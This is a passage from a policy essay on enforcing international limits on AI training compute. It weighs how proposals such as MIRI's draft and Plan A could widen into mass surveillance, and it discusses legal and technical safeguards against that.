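| 1,000 | Smaller cloud companies, large universities, banks, drug companies | Purchases, ownership, totals of chip-hours | Officials who can delay approvals; competitors with access to leaked records |
| 100 | Small firms, university departments, innocent businesses with similar equipment | Invoices, electricity use, the inside of the building | Inspectors and police looking for other offenses |
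| 16 | Any business or wealthy hobbyist that could house two servers | Bank and meter records of a great many innocent people | Police, tax and immigration authorities |
| Home computers | Nearly everyone | Programs, files and internet traffic | Whoever controls the government |

Monitoring the use of finished models breaks this order by exposing the most people at the top of the table, because the largest data centers serve the public. A government could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP without reading any conversations, but to stop dangerous uses of AI it would have to scan millions of them, even if they all passed through ten buildings.

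Enforcement does not need mass surveillance today if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Finishing a run of that size within a year takes around 10,000 chips, and by the estimate cited earlier the world has at most about 1,300 data centers that large. It is more plausible that the MIRI draft would lead to mass surveillance, because inspectors looking for 16 hidden chips would go through the records of many innocent firms, and the limits on research would require monitoring thousands of specialists as well. This is still much less than routine observation of the whole population, but it would be a heavy intrusion for the people affected.

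The claim about the future is stronger. Alexander concedes that completely stopping the progress that makes training cheap might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and says Plan A is meant to finish before they become necessary. Whether it would finish in time depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10^28 FLOP when the deal begins in 2029. Sixteen H100s do 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the requirement has to fall 50,000-fold before they can reach that capability in a year-long run. To prevent this until 2040, the yearly fall g must satisfy

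g^11 < 50,000, which gives g < 2.7.

At Ho's best guess of 10, it would take less than five years before 16 chips were enough to reach the capability. Plan A therefore has to slow research considerably, as well as control chips. It aims to slow research by banning some kinds and steering companies toward larger training runs. But companies must publish the methods they find, and a hidden project could use them too.

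A commenter in the AI Futures Project's announcement thread wanted much stricter rules, including security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they know. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to them if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm. So even people who want to avoid policing individuals may consider it if better training methods threaten to undo the limits on hardware.

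Rather than go further, a government could stop enforcing the ban on small runs and spend the time it had gained on defenses, such as better vaccines or more secure software, that would make a dangerous model less harmful. Mass surveillance becomes necessary only if the government insists on stopping every small run as well.

The third claim, that governments stretch their powers, has good support in counterterrorism. The Patriot Act of 2001 let American investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. A secret court accepted that this allowed the bulk collection of millions of people's phone records. The public got proof only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the court's order. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is a smaller example, since officials stretched export law to cover the company's own staff in the United States.

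International inspections have a different record. Inspections under New START ended, and states have never used the challenge inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A state can resist foreign inspectors more easily than a citizen can refuse the police. The domestic powers a government acquires to carry out an AI treaty are therefore more likely to grow than the powers of the treaty's inspectors.

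### How the 2023 prediction turned out

The reply to *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* was right about the general direction. Training over the internet has improved, as Covenant-72B showed, and proposals have become more invasive. Shavit's 2023 design covered data centers. MIRI's covers any cluster above 16 H100s, and MIRI responded to distributed training by adding a memory limit that covers even smaller clusters. Scher's 2026 list of ways to check research includes monitoring researchers' devices and scanning every prompt on declared chips.

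Distributed training explains only part of this. MIRI's limits on research are mainly a response to better algorithms, a threat that would exist even if nobody could train models over the internet.

The main proposals also do not extend enforcement to households. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rejected slowing household broadband as too great a burden, and Scher and colleagues called monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable. Plan A, published after most of these, starts with much larger owners of computing hardware than MIRI's proposal does. No government has yet adopted a system for verifying limits on training, so the prediction that governments would pass over methods that protect privacy remains untested.

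### Safeguards

Equipment that cannot read private data protects people better than a rule against reading it. If a power sensor can report only whether a chip is training, a future government learns little from it without installing something else. But officials can repurpose a tap that carries unencrypted data as soon as the rule changes. Privacy-preserving checks therefore reduce what enforcement reveals today and make enforcement harder to expand. These checks don't work on hidden computers, since inspectors can't attach a sensor to a machine they haven't found.

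A law can limit how officials use the information. For example, it could let them use chip and electricity records only to enforce the training limit, and forbid courts to accept the records as evidence of tax evasion or drug offenses. The phone records case shows that narrow wording isn't enough when a secret court interprets it. The law would also need to require published rulings, penalties for misuse, and an outside auditor who could see how officials used the records.

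Sharing control between countries makes it harder for one of them to turn the system against another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, sees this as an improvement in Plan A, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A country that could switch off only its opponents' chips would be tempted to do so, but if it triggered a worldwide loss of compute, it would suffer too. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. It recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can withdraw.

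Shared control does much less to protect citizens. China would have little reason to object if the US government read Americans' conversations, and the United States could do little about surveillance in China. People's protection from their own government has to come from courts, legislatures, and auditors who have the right to publish what they find. Those institutions are much weaker in China, so the same treaty would leave Chinese users more exposed than American ones.

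Expiry dates force lawmakers to vote again if they want to keep a power. The power used to collect phone records in bulk had an expiry date, and Congress renewed the power several times. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, only after the leak two years earlier had shown the public what the program did. It let the power lapse in 2020, so the expiry date did work, but it took more than 18 years.

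An AI limit would be even harder to end. As Matthew Barnett argues, nobody may be able to show that lifting it is safe, and a rival might use a known end date to prepare for a race. A legal minimum size might work better than an end date. The law could forbid officials to search for clusters below, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents unless the legislature passed a new act. Officials could not then extend the search to smaller owners as costs fell without a public decision. Legislators might still make the wrong decision, but voters would know about it.

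### Surveillance and concentrated power without enforcement

Leaving training unrestricted would not keep governments from watching people. According to reporting in *The Atlantic* cited by Yank-Jacobs (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude to analyze data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. Anthropic refused. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written after OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, proposes that developers track the use of AI for mass surveillance as they track hacking and bioweapons. A limit on new training would not prevent such surveillance, because existing models can already do much of the work.

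Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a few companies, or in whichever government took control of them. Alexander fears that the winner of the race could capture most of the income that now goes to workers. Plan A predicts that under its deal, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates a 42% chance of a great future under the plan and a 10% chance if the race continues. These are Lifland's guesses about his own plan, and they do not give the chance of tyranny separately. A government could also end up with both powerful AI and the enforcement system, which would be worse for liberty than either alone.

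A disaster might bring harsher controls than any of these plans would. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* makes the same point with the COVID-19 lockdowns, which would have seemed an outrageous violation of liberty a few months earlier. If an AI system killed thousands of people, frightened legislators would probably spend little time considering privacy. Someone who cares only about liberty might therefore accept modest limits on training now to make a crackdown less likely. This argument supports only limits that reduce the chance of a disaster, and it gets weaker as the limits become more intrusive.

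Buterin thinks the disagreement over Plan A is mostly about how soon superintelligence will come. In his view, the plan's downsides are absurd if AI remains an ordinary technology, but if superintelligence is likely by 2030, every alternative looks naive too. He suggests agreeing in advance on events that would make both sides more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. Skeptics could accept this because they don't expect such events. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because developers have already pushed ahead despite what people once considered obvious warning signs.

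An advance agreement would at least let legislators write the safeguards while they were calm. But Buterin's triggers are mostly harms that a powerful model might cause, so the model would already exist by the time a trigger occurred. Limits on training would be too late to stop that model, and the pressure to monitor how people use AI would be greatest.
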